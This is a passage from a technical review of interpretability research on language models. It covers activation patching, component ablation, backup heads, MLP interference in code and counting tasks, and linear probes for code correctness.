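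The models also wrote three test assertions for each function. Conflicts between the wording and the code lowered the share of correct assertions by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. Up to 15% of the assertions used an input for which the wording and the code imply the same value, so they passed without exposing the conflict.

The researchers kept a pair of programs only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and followed the misleading wording in the other. This rule suits the experiment, which needs the two versions to produce different answers, but it also guarantees some of the loss. These losses therefore do not estimate how often an outdated comment misleads a model in practice.

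### Why the tokens have to line up

As with CREME's prompts, a change in the number of tokens could put copied states in the wrong place, such as a closing bracket's state at a colon. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore chose changes that kept the number of tokens the same in all four models. They started copying at the first difference because tokens before it have identical states in both runs. Tokens after the change have the same text and position in both runs, so any difference in their states must have come from the changed word through attention.

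This requirement rules out changes such as a missing preposition or an extra line of code, and two versions that match token for token are hard to find in longer files.

### A score for interpretation, not correctness

For each pair of programs, Abdelsalam and colleagues compared the logits of two candidate answers. Let $m$ be the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the destination run's answer, where the source run is the one the state is copied from. Recovery is the share of the gap in $m$ between the two unpatched runs that the copied state closes. This is the logit-difference score that Zhang and Nanda recommend, with a swapped word as the corruption. To avoid inflated percentages, Abdelsalam and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.1 logits.

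The model can be wrong about the code in the prompt even when recovery is 1. Suppose the comment mentions even numbers but the code now tests for odd ones. Copying states from the aligned program pushes the model to answer as if the code still tested for even numbers.

The researchers copied states in both directions for both kinds of conflict, which gives four combinations. Only copying from the aligned program into the one with misleading wording pushes the model towards the answer that the code in the prompt would produce. The score therefore measures which interpretation the model follows, and high recovery is not evidence that the copied state represents correctness.

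Recovery need not change the model's answer either. If $m$ is −3 in the destination run and +1 in the source run, a recovery of 0.52 raises $m$ to only −0.92, so the model still ranks its original answer higher.

### Information in transit

The experiment made 720 comparisons, one for each of 45 programs, two kinds of conflict, four models and two directions. Recovery followed the same pattern in most of them:

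| Restored state | Layer of best recovery (median) | Best recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate "carrier" tokens | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

In one Qwen example, recovery was high first at the changed word "odd", then at a 0 in the code's parity test, and finally at the last token.

The architecture determines both ends of this pattern. Replacing the changed word's embedding turns one prompt into the other, so recovery before the first layer must be exactly 1. A few layers later it should still be close to 1, because little of the difference has reached other tokens. At the final layer, recovery at the last token must also be 1, as in the traces of facts. The table gives the best recovery over all layers, so the figure for the last token could not have been much lower.

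In the layers between, the information has to move from the changed word to the end of the prompt. A recovery peak along that route shows where the information is at that depth, but the layer at the peak may only have passed it on. Similarly, the peak at layer 2 doesn't show that the model works out the meaning of "odd" there. Restoring the word's state at layer 20 may fail because information from the corrupted version has already reached later tokens, even if the restored state still encodes the word.

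The early site for facts is less predictable from the architecture, because Meng and colleagues corrupted a whole name and restored only its last token, whereas Abdelsalam and colleagues restored everything they had changed.

The carriers are the informative part of the result, because attention could have taken the information directly to the last token. The researchers counted a token as a carrier if restoring it gave a recovery of at least 0.3, so the carriers' median recovery of 0.52 comes from a group selected for high values. They found 2,640 carriers, an average of 3.67 per comparison, but the median comparison had only one, so a minority must have had many more.

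It is unclear what the model does at a carrier. At the 0 in the parity test, it might combine "odd" with the condition in the code, or it might just hold the word until a later layer uses it. Restoring the whole hidden state cannot show which. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tracing the paths between components. Another option is to apply the severed-MLP test at the carriers.

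When the models wrote tests, the effect of the changed word also passed through text they had generated. For this experiment, the prompt included the model's own assertion up to the expected value, such as `assert compute(4) ==`. Recovery peaked at about layer 2 for the changed word, layers 8–10 for carriers in the original prompt, layers 11–13 for carriers in the generated text, and the final layer for the last token. In experiments on whole programs, restoring only the prompt's states may therefore not correct the output once a model has written a few tokens under the wrong interpretation, because those tokens can pass it on.

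### From brewing to resolution

In *From Brewing to Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how an answer develops at the last token of the prompt. They gave 16 models short Python programs followed by a comment such as "The value of result is", and the answer was always a single digit. Most of their detailed results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0.

They applied two tests to the hidden state after every layer. The first was a linear probe trained to predict the answer from the state. For the second, they copied the state into a prompt that contained only the closing comment, not the program, and ran the remaining layers. They subtracted the logits that this prompt produces on its own, because those logits strongly favour the digit 1.

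An answer is "available" from the first layer where the probe gets it right, and "ready" from the first layer where both tests do. Brewing is the stretch between the two. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers became available at 14% of the model's depth on average and ready at 50%, and brewing lasted 10.7 layers. Resolution is what happens afterwards, or fails to happen:

- **Resolved** (41.5% of programs): the answer becomes ready, and the model's output is right.
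- **Overprocessed** (26.4%): the answer becomes ready, but the output is wrong.
- **Misresolved** (8.5%): the answer never becomes ready, and the late layers settle on a wrong digit.
- **Unresolved** (23.7%): the answer never becomes ready, and the late layers settle on nothing.

These shares leave out the 2.7% of programs for which the probe never found the answer.

Whether an answer counts as ready depends on the test used. Among programs whose answer never became ready, the model still gave the right digit 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The second test removes the program, so it misses any answer that the model completes by attending back to the code.

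To validate the stages, the researchers copied states into another neutral prompt, "The value of x is". The model produced the right digit 3–18% of the time with states from before readiness and 20–44% of the time with states from the layer where readiness began. This is weaker support than it looks because the new prompt is almost the same as the one that defined readiness, so some increase was to be expected. However, the model now had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

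In another intervention, which bears more directly on overprocessing, the researchers blended the state from the layer where the answer became ready into the state two layers higher, at a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the overprocessed programs they tested, averaged over six kinds of task. Replacing the higher state outright corrected only 10.4%, partly because the earlier state is a much shorter vector. But blending also reduced accuracy on programs the model had solved, from 100% to an average of 77%, so the earlier state is not simply better than the later one.

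### Loops and their unrolled twins

Chen and colleagues then asked why the model handles loops better than the same steps written out. One of their programs starts with `a = 3` and `b = 4` and runs the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times in a loop. The matched program writes that line out four times instead. Both return 5. In tasks like this, where two variables depend on each other, the model resolved 33.5% of the loops but only 14.6% of the unrolled versions.

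The matched programs do not line up token by token. The unrolled program repeats a line, and in the published example the loop version also receives its starting values as arguments, while the unrolled version sets them inside the function. The comparison still works because both prompts end with the same comment, so the last token serves the same purpose in each.

For 107 matched pairs, the researchers converted the last token's hidden state into logits after each layer, as if that layer were the final one. They then subtracted the correct digit's logit in the unrolled run from its logit in the loop run. The difference stayed small through layer 21. From layer 22 the logit was clearly higher in the loop run, and the difference reached 2.76 at layer 26.

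Because each layer adds its outputs to the residual stream, the researchers could divide the loop's gains between components:

| Contribution to the loop's advantage | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 22 to 27 together | +1.34 | −0.97 |
| Layer 26 alone | +1.35 | −0.05 |

Layer 26 accounts for the entire MLP total, so the contributions of the other five MLPs roughly cancel out. But the two totals give a net gain of only 0.37, far less than the peak of 2.76. Layer 27 may remove much of the lead, or the two calculations may scale the logits differently. The split is good evidence that the layer 26 MLP favours the loop, but it does not explain the whole advantage.

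### Copying the loop's MLP output

A decomposition only describes the two runs, so Chen and colleagues also tested the MLPs causally. They took 70 pairs in which the model got the unrolled program wrong and copied MLP outputs from the loop run into the unrolled run.

| Copied into the unrolled run | Gain in the right digit's logit | Share of the gap closed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, from the twin | 0.87 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
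| MLP output at layer 26, from the twin | 0.47 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26, from the twin | 0.17 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from a random donor | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

In the first row, 57 of the 70 answers stayed wrong. If the researchers had reported only the share of the gap, readers could have concluded that two MLPs explain most of the difference between loops and unrolled code.

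Both figures can be true because the gap measures only the right digit's logit. Suppose that logit is 14.0 in the unrolled run and 15.0 in the loop run, while a wrong digit has a logit of 15.5 in the unrolled run. Closing 80% of the gap raises the right digit to 14.8, and closing all of it raises it to 15.0, so the model would still output the wrong digit in either case. The model may also have answered some of the loop programs incorrectly, which would limit how many corrections their outputs could produce.

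The reverse can happen when two digits are nearly tied, because a small gain is enough to change the answer. Adding layer 25 to the transplant raised the share of the gap closed from 59.8% to 82.6%, while the number of corrections rose from 1 to 13. Neither measure predicts the other, so experiments of this kind have to report both.

Dividing each gain in the table by its percentage of the gap should give roughly the same gap every time, but the results range from 0.71 to 1.56. The researchers probably calculated a percentage for each pair and then averaged them, which would give pairs with small gaps a large influence on the reported percentages.

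#### What the random donor controls for

The random donor's MLP output closed 29.5% of the gap, even though it came from an unrelated program and had no particular connection to the answer. One explanation is that a late MLP output from almost any of these programs makes digits in general more likely, since the answer to every prompt is a digit. That would raise the right digit's logit without giving it an advantage over the other digits. A score based on the difference between the logits of the right digit and the strongest wrong digit would have removed this effect.

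The donor's output went in at layer 26 only, so it should be compared with the twin's output at that layer, not with the 82.6% for two layers. An unrelated program therefore provides about half of the 59.8%. The corrected answers, 1 of 70 against 0 of 70, are no evidence of a difference. The 13 corrections are the strongest result in the table, but there is no random donor at the same two layers to compare them with.

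An unrelated donor program that returns the same answer would be a still more useful control. Layers 25 and 26 are close to the output, and their MLPs may simply be writing the digit 5. If so, MLP outputs from an unrelated program that also returns 5 should correct about as many answers as those from the loop twin. If the twin's outputs corrected more, they would have to contain something more specific to the computation.

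*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used a control of this kind to overturn a promising result. Silencing one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. This suggested that the head might carry the instruction to add or subtract. But copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, less than the 1.338 increase from copying its output from another subtraction prompt. The head carried something about the prompt that affected the score, but not the instruction to add.

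### Why the site is later than for facts

Layers 25 and 26 are the third-last and second-last in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For facts in GPT-2 XL, the best window of MLPs covered layers 13 to 22 out of 48. The two experiments differ in more than the task, so comparing them doesn't show that models recall facts in the middle of the network and work out programs near the end.

The middle-layer site for facts is at the last token of the subject, whereas Chen and colleagues studied the last token of the prompt. Facts also have a late site at the last token of the prompt, so the difference in token position could account for much of the difference in depth. It does not explain why MLPs mattered more for the loops, since attention dominated the late site for facts.

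The measures also differ, and the one used in the code experiment favours late layers. Meng and colleagues compared restored runs with a damaged one. Chen and colleagues subtracted one intact run from another, which cancels anything the two programs have in common. If middle-layer MLPs do the same essential work for both programs, they contribute nothing to the difference. Dividing the logits between components also counts only what each component writes directly towards the answer, so it misses any information that an MLP in layer 12 supplies to layer 26. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the transplant across the lower layers, where such indirect effects would have shown up.

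The task may still matter. A model can learn the location of the Space Needle in training, but it has to work out the result of a new program from the prompt. It may not do this in the late MLPs, however. The probe could first decode the answer at similar depths for loops and unrolled programs, and the twins separated only later. This fits a model largely forming the answer by the middle layers, then expressing it more strongly in one case than the other.

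The role of the MLPs may not extend to other models either. Chen and colleagues tested the loop advantage only in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In a related analysis, they looked for the components that let a wrong digit overtake the right one in overprocessed programs. The change happened late in all the model families, but it was due mainly to attention in the Qwen2.5 base models and mainly to MLPs in the Llama models and DeepSeek-Coder.

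To separate the effects of task, token position and measure, researchers would need to test one model on both facts and programs, restore MLP outputs at every layer for both the informative tokens and the last token, and score both tasks the same way.

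## Switching components off: necessity, redundancy and interference

Restoration tests whether a clean state is enough to bring the answer back in a corrupted run. Even restoring MLP outputs at every layer would not show whether the model needs those MLPs when its input is intact, which is tested by silencing them in an intact run. The two tests often give different results for the same component.

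### An OR gate and an AND gate

Suppose that components A and B both feed into C, and that the model answers correctly when C outputs 1. A and B each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and silencing one of them also sets its output to 0. C could combine them in either of two ways:

$$C_{\text{OR}} = \min(1,\, A + B), \qquad C_{\text{AND}} = \max(0,\, A + B - 1)$$

| Run | Output with the OR gate | Output with the AND gate |
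|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A silenced | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two logic gates to show that restoring a component and silencing it are not opposite tests. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough to produce the answer, so restoring A recovers it, but silencing A leaves it intact. An AND gate needs both, so silencing A removes the answer, but restoring A doesn't recover it while B is still corrupted.

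C might also add its inputs, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls an ADDER gate. Either test would then show that A provides half of the output. The paper also describes how a search can miss a component if it restores components one after another and leaves each one restored. With an AND gate, restoring A changes nothing and then restoring B recovers everything, so the search identifies only B. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends running both kinds of test and combining the results.

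Restoration can also fail to reveal that a component in a lower layer is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next token, and a neuron in the layer above responds to "Nobel" and "Peace" together. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Yet silencing the head in a clean run would break the completion. The neuron's clean output already includes the head's contribution, so a recovery peak at the neuron does not show that the head is dispensable.

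Silencing a component by setting its output to zero also gives ambiguous results, because it removes everything the component contributes, including any help with continuing an English sentence. It can also give later layers an input unlike any in training. Inserting the component's output from a prompt about another subject would keep the contributions shared across prompts, as swapping the subject does in restoration experiments. A common compromise is to insert the component's average output over many prompts.

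### Blocking attention during factual recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used silencing to study how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts. For each model, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

They first stopped the prompt's last token from drawing information from the subject's tokens, by setting its attention to them to zero in a window of adjacent layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). They blocked several layers at once because information can still pass through layers outside the window. When the window lay in the middle to upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which specify the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in lower layers. The last token therefore seems to gather information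 about the relation first and about the subject later.

They then converted the hidden state at the last subject token into scores for every token in the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Silencing ten adjacent early-layer MLPs at the last subject token cut this share by about 88%, while silencing attention cut it by less than 30%.

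The answer emerges at the end of the prompt. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one layer's attention output had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention did more than copy the most prominent property. Geva and colleagues conclude that early MLPs add many properties to the subject's state, and that attention later extracts the one that completes the prompt. In 30.2% of the extractions, they found a head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention may store some of the associations too.

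Enrichment is consistent with the severed-MLP test, which also showed that MLPs process the subject at its last token. But silencing points to lower layers than restoration does, since restoring MLPs in GPT-2 XL worked best in the window from layer 13 to 22. This difference would arise if the MLPs formed an AND gate, where the later ones need the early ones but restoring the early ones alone is not enough. Silencing ten early MLPs may also do general damage. As Zhang and Nanda noted, the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task, so part of the 88% may have little to do with facts.

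The relative contributions of attention and MLPs to factual recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of each kind of module directly, arguing that the severed test does not suppress attention enough. In Qwen-based models, early attention at the last subject token contributed more to recall than the MLPs did.

Even a single model may recall a fact through several mechanisms. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes independent mechanisms that each add to the correct answer's score. Switching one off would then lower that score without showing where the model stores the fact.

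### Five MLPs, neuron by neuron

None of these experiments explains how MLPs turn a name into properties. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out at the level of single neurons. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

For two-token names, they reduced the lookup to five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6. These MLPs take as input the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and their output indicates the sport. This part of the model gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

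Adding up evidence from the two names would not work. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but it does not follow that Michael Duncan did. Each athlete needs something like an AND gate, which a single neuron could provide by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons do this independently, each going straight from the names to the athlete's properties. Three findings contradicted it:

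- Cutting the connections between the MLPs did significant damage, especially for connections from layer 2. Later MLPs therefore build on the results of earlier ones.
- A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should help with every fact about him. The researchers silenced neurons one at a time and compared the effects on nine such facts. The effects were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers are both years.
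- Neurons that directly affected the answer responded to the combination of names mainly because earlier MLPs had already combined them. The neuron's own non-linearity typically accounted for only about 23% of the effect.

For the last test, they measured the average activation $E$ of a neuron over names with and without a given first name $A$ and surname $B$:

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

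The result is 0 if the neuron adds the two names, 1 if it acts as a perfect AND gate, and −1 if it acts as a perfect OR gate.

Their other hypothesis was that the first of these MLPs scramble the names, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and that later ones look up the scrambled version. If the pure form of this hypothesis were true, a probe would find nothing about the sport until the lookup began. Instead, probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The results did not rule out a looser version, but the researchers describe it as extremely hard to falsify.

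One neuron in layer 5 did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes. Silencing it by replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while replacing its output with zero raised the loss to 0.559. The measured effect was therefore more than three times as large with zero as with the average. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

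Nanda and colleagues say they "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup. They located it in five MLPs and reproduced its answers, but could not explain how it works. They recommend studying the representation these layers produce instead of how the layers compute it.

### Backups that start working after damage

In the OR gate, B was already fully active, but some components in real models contribute little until another is switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A component that adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit would then seem to add only 0.3 when it is switched off.

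The best-known case is the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, where three name mover heads write the correct name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that silencing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads, which earlier researchers had identified, raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The name movers would therefore seem unimportant if judged only by the change in the output.

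Silencing each head separately would also miss the backups, because they do little in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore silence every other head twice, once with the main heads working and once with them silenced. Let $S$ be the set of main heads, $u$ the head under test and $z_M$ the model's logits with the set $M$ silenced. The score of $u$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

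where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. In the OR gate, silencing B changes nothing while A works but changes the output by 1 once A is silent, so B scores 1. In the AND gate, B matters only while A works, so it scores −1. An irrelevant component scores 0.

A ranking by this score placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The result depended on which heads the researchers silenced. When they silenced other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%.

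They also checked that the top eight heads in the ranking compensate for the loss of the name movers. After silencing the name movers, they froze these eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that the heads could not adjust to the damage. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, with a wide spread, and 0.57 for the eight known backups. The top eight therefore do not match the known backups exactly, and they include other heads that matter after the damage.

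Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured compensation in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete account of a copying behaviour worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

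Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads, and their method requires knowing the main components in advance. Their results still affect how to interpret silencing an MLP. If the model's answer doesn't change, the MLP may be irrelevant or it may have a backup, and silencing that MLP alone can't show which.

### Repairing answers by removing an MLP

Silencing a component can also improve the output. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions on which a model gives the right option the highest likelihood but generates a wrong answer. Such failures were uncommon but recurred across models, and 35 of 303 evaluations met the researchers' criterion for them.

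In six cases, they silenced one MLP and counted how many of these wrong answers became right. They compared this with silencing that layer's attention or the whole layer. As a further control, they silenced the MLP on a healthy panel, a separate set of questions the model already answered correctly.

| Model and task | Repaired: MLP silenced | Repaired: attention silenced | Repaired: layer silenced | Healthy answers broken |
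|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | 90.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | 85.9% | 23.6% | 62.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B (QAT), LogiQA | 83.1% | 4.2% | 67.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PIQA | 87.5% | 17.5% | 75.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 67.6% | 33.8% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (pruned), PIQA | 92.0% | 36.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% |

A model labelled QAT was trained to tolerate low-precision weights, and the researchers had removed some weights from the pruned model. All the tasks are question answering, and none involves code. LogiQA tests logic, PIQA tests everyday physics, and ARC-Challenge tests school science.

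Silencing an MLP adds no information about the question, so when this corrects an answer, the correct answer must already have been available to the model. The MLP had been interfering, which means its output outweighed or disrupted the contributions that favoured the right answer.

PIQA has only two options, so any intervention that changes a wrong answer makes it right. But if removing an MLP simply scrambled the answers, it would also have made many correct answers wrong, and at most 2.9% of the correct PIQA answers changed. The LogiQA results are harder to explain by chance, because its questions have four options. These controls make the evidence stronger than that from the MLP-silencing rescues Han and colleagues reported for Llama-3.

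Li and colleagues could also produce the failure on purpose by pushing the output of one MLP along a chosen direction. They tested this in six cases that only partly overlap with those in the table. Pushing one way repaired 42.5–97.5% of the failures, and pushing the other way broke 10.0–97.5% of healthy answers. The wide ranges suggest that the same direction does not explain every case equally well. There is also not always one decisive MLP. In a pruned Qwen2.5-7B, the repairs were spread over layers 12 and 16.

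### Counting closing parentheses

For code, the closest evidence of interference comes from a task about closing parentheses. After `print(str(str(123`, a model has to output `)))`, which is a single token in the tokenizers of the models in these studies. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) examined how CodeLlama-7b does this. They converted each component's output into logits and compared the correct token with a token that is one parenthesis short.

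Two attention heads attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open. The head in layer 30 promoted the right number of parentheses, but the head in layer 27 always promoted two, so it helped when the answer was two and hurt when it was three or four. When two or three parentheses were needed, the strongest contributions against the right token came from MLPs.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, extended the work to seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In CodeLlama, the head in layer 30 chose correctly among the four possible tokens almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time. GPT-2 XL always failed when it had to close three or four parentheses, even though some of its heads favoured the right token. Multiplying the outputs of ten such heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2 raised its accuracy from 0%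 to about 100%.

The researchers boosted the same heads whatever the correct number of parentheses was, and performance on the easier versions did not drop. The boost therefore did not simply favour long rows of parentheses. They also tested CodeLlama, Llama 2 and Pythia on HumanEval after boosting 20 heads. CodeLlama solved one problem fewer than before, Pythia one more and Llama 2 nine more.

Boosting MLP neurons did little, and in GPT-2 XL boosting sixty of them had no effect on the version with three parentheses. Under the key-value reading, this may be because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed value vector. It can favour some tokens when its coefficient is positive and others when it is negative, but it can't single out four different answers. For example, one neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average coefficient of −1.04 when the answer is `)` and 1.29 when it is `))))`,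 but in the second case it also promotes the wrong token `)))`.

Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail because faulty components overshadow sound ones. Boosting the sound heads shows that the model had the information it needed, but switching off the faulty components would test more directly whether they overshadow the sound ones. The prompts were also synthetic and nearly identical in form.

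These experiments also found redundancy. In Pythia-6.9b, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%. A head's importance in a patching experiment poorly predicted whether boosting it would help. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten well-chosen heads gave nearly perfect accuracy, but also boosting five others that patching had identified as important, and which act at earlier tokens, reduced it to 4%.

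### An overwritten count

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes a failure that seems to fit the same pattern. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, although a probe can read the correct count from the hidden states almost perfectly after every layer. Venkatesh converted the states into predictions and found that the MLP in layer 14 changes the leading digit to 8, whether the list has 8 words or 15. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count.

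Silencing this MLP never corrected the answer. With ten apples the model still answered 8, and with twelve or fifteen it answered 16. A probe could read the correct count, but the model's leading prediction before the MLP was 12, not 10. The MLP affects the wrong answer, but the 1B model may be unable to turn the count into the right output even with the MLP silenced.

Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence. When asked to count ten apples in a list separated by spaces, it answers 14, but it answers correctly when the list uses commas. The MLP in layer 26 pushes the answer towards 14 with spaces and away from it with commas. When Venkatesh set that MLP's output to zero, the right number became more likely relative to the wrong one at all six list lengths he tested, but the model answered correctly only for eight apples. Replacing the MLP's output with its average gave correct answers for eight,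 nine and eleven.

That average came from lists of ten different words, for which the model answers 11. The replacement may therefore have pushed the model towards numbers near 11, which would help explain why it answered 11 for both ten and eleven apples. A cleaner test would use an average from prompts with many different answers.

### Two explanations for the same recovery

If restoring an MLP's clean output brings back the right answer, that alone doesn't show that the MLP supplied it. The clean output may provide information that the corrupted run failed to retrieve, or it may replace an output that was interfering with the right answer, which comes from elsewhere in the model.

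An example with invented numbers shows that restoration can't tell these apart. The right answer's lead is its logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. Suppose this lead is the sum of one MLP's contribution and the contribution of everything else.

| | Failed retrieval | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of everything else | −1 | +2 |
| MLP's contribution, clean run | +3 | 0 |
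| MLP's contribution, corrupted run | 0 | −3 |
| Lead in the clean run | +2 | +2 |
| Lead in the corrupted run | −1 | −1 |
| Corrupted run, MLP restored | +2 | +2 |
| Corrupted run, MLP silenced | −1 | +2 |

Recovery is 1 in both columns. Silencing the MLP in the corrupted run distinguishes them, because this repairs the answer only if the MLP was interfering. Silencing it in the clean run is a second check, because this breaks the answer only if the MLP was supplying something. The results will rarely be this clear in a real model, where an MLP can both supply something and interfere, and later components may behave differently without it.

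The same ambiguity affects Chen and colleagues' transplant of two late MLPs from loops into unrolled programs. The loop's MLPs may have added support for the right digit, or the unrolled program's own MLPs may have been suppressing it. Silencing those two MLPs in the unrolled run would help to show which. Suppression is plausible, because in the programs Chen and colleagues classed as overprocessed, the model had the right answer ready and then lost it.

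For whole programs, researchers could switch off the MLPs at a key layer on tasks that the model fails and measure the change in Pass@1. They would also need a control set of tasks that the model already solves, because an MLP that causes errors in one program may be necessary for another.

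## Reading code correctness from hidden states

Restoring or silencing a component changes the output, but does not show whether any hidden state represents a program as right or wrong. Researchers look for such a state by training probes on hidden states to predict which programs pass their tests. The probes often do much better than chance, but it is harder to establish what information they rely on and whether the model uses that information when writing code.

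### Probes and contrast directions

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Training sets the weights so that correct programs tend to score higher than incorrect ones. A simpler method sets $w$ to the contrast direction, which is the average state for correct programs minus the average state for incorrect ones.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The correct programs for two tasks give the states (2, 5) and (4, 2), and the incorrect ones give (1, 3) and (3, 0). The averages are (3, 3.5) and (2, 1.5), and the contrast direction is their difference, (1, 2). A new program with the state (2, 3) then scores 2 + 6 = 8, and one with the state (3, 1) scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the first looks more likely to be correct.

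If the later layers used only the first number, changing the second from 3 to 0 would lower the first program's score from 8 to 2 without changing the model's output. In that case, the direction would still separate correct from incorrect programs, but most of the score would come from information the later layers don't use. The second number might also reflect something merely correlated with correctness, such as program length.

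Real models have a related gap. In the 16 models that Chen and colleagues studied, there was a stretch of layers where a probe could read a program's output but the model's own later layers couldn't yet decode it. This stretch, called brewing, took up 24–42% of the models' depth.

### A correct program among three wrong ones

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for a correctness direction in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. They showed each model a task with either a correct or an incorrect program, recorded the last token's state after every layer, and took the difference between the two programs' states. They then centred these differences and used the axis of greatest variation as the direction, rather than the average difference. They chose the best layer on separate tasks,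 then used the direction to pick the correct program from four.

Ranking programs by the hidden-state direction put the correct program first 41–61% of the time on HumanEval and 50–56% on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. For the task of summing the odd elements in even positions, CodeLlama assigned a higher probability to a program that looped over the odd positions than to the correct one, but ranking by the direction put the correct program first.

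However, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong ones were always failed attempts by language models, so the direction might detect the style of a reference solution rather than correctness. The two kinds of program certainly differed. On BigCodeBench, choosing the program to which the model assigned the highest probability was right only about 5% of the time, far below chance.

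A second experiment avoided this problem by ranking only model-written programs. On BigCodeBench, the best version of the method raised Pass@1 by 51.1%, while choosing at random raised it by 32.5%. The direction therefore contains some information beyond the style of the reference solutions, but random choice would have produced much of the improvement.

### Pairs that differ by one fault

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) compares 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model. Subtracting averages generally worked better than the original method, but no other choice was consistently best. For example, averaging the states of all the program's tokens gave 71–77% accuracy in one setup on BigCodeBench, against 48–54% for the last token, but the last token did better on HumanEval.

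They also made cleaner pairs by introducing a single fault into a reference solution, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and keeping only the edits that failed the tests. A direction fitted on these pairs separated 83.3% of new pairs on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. The researchers then used it for the harder task of choosing among four programs.

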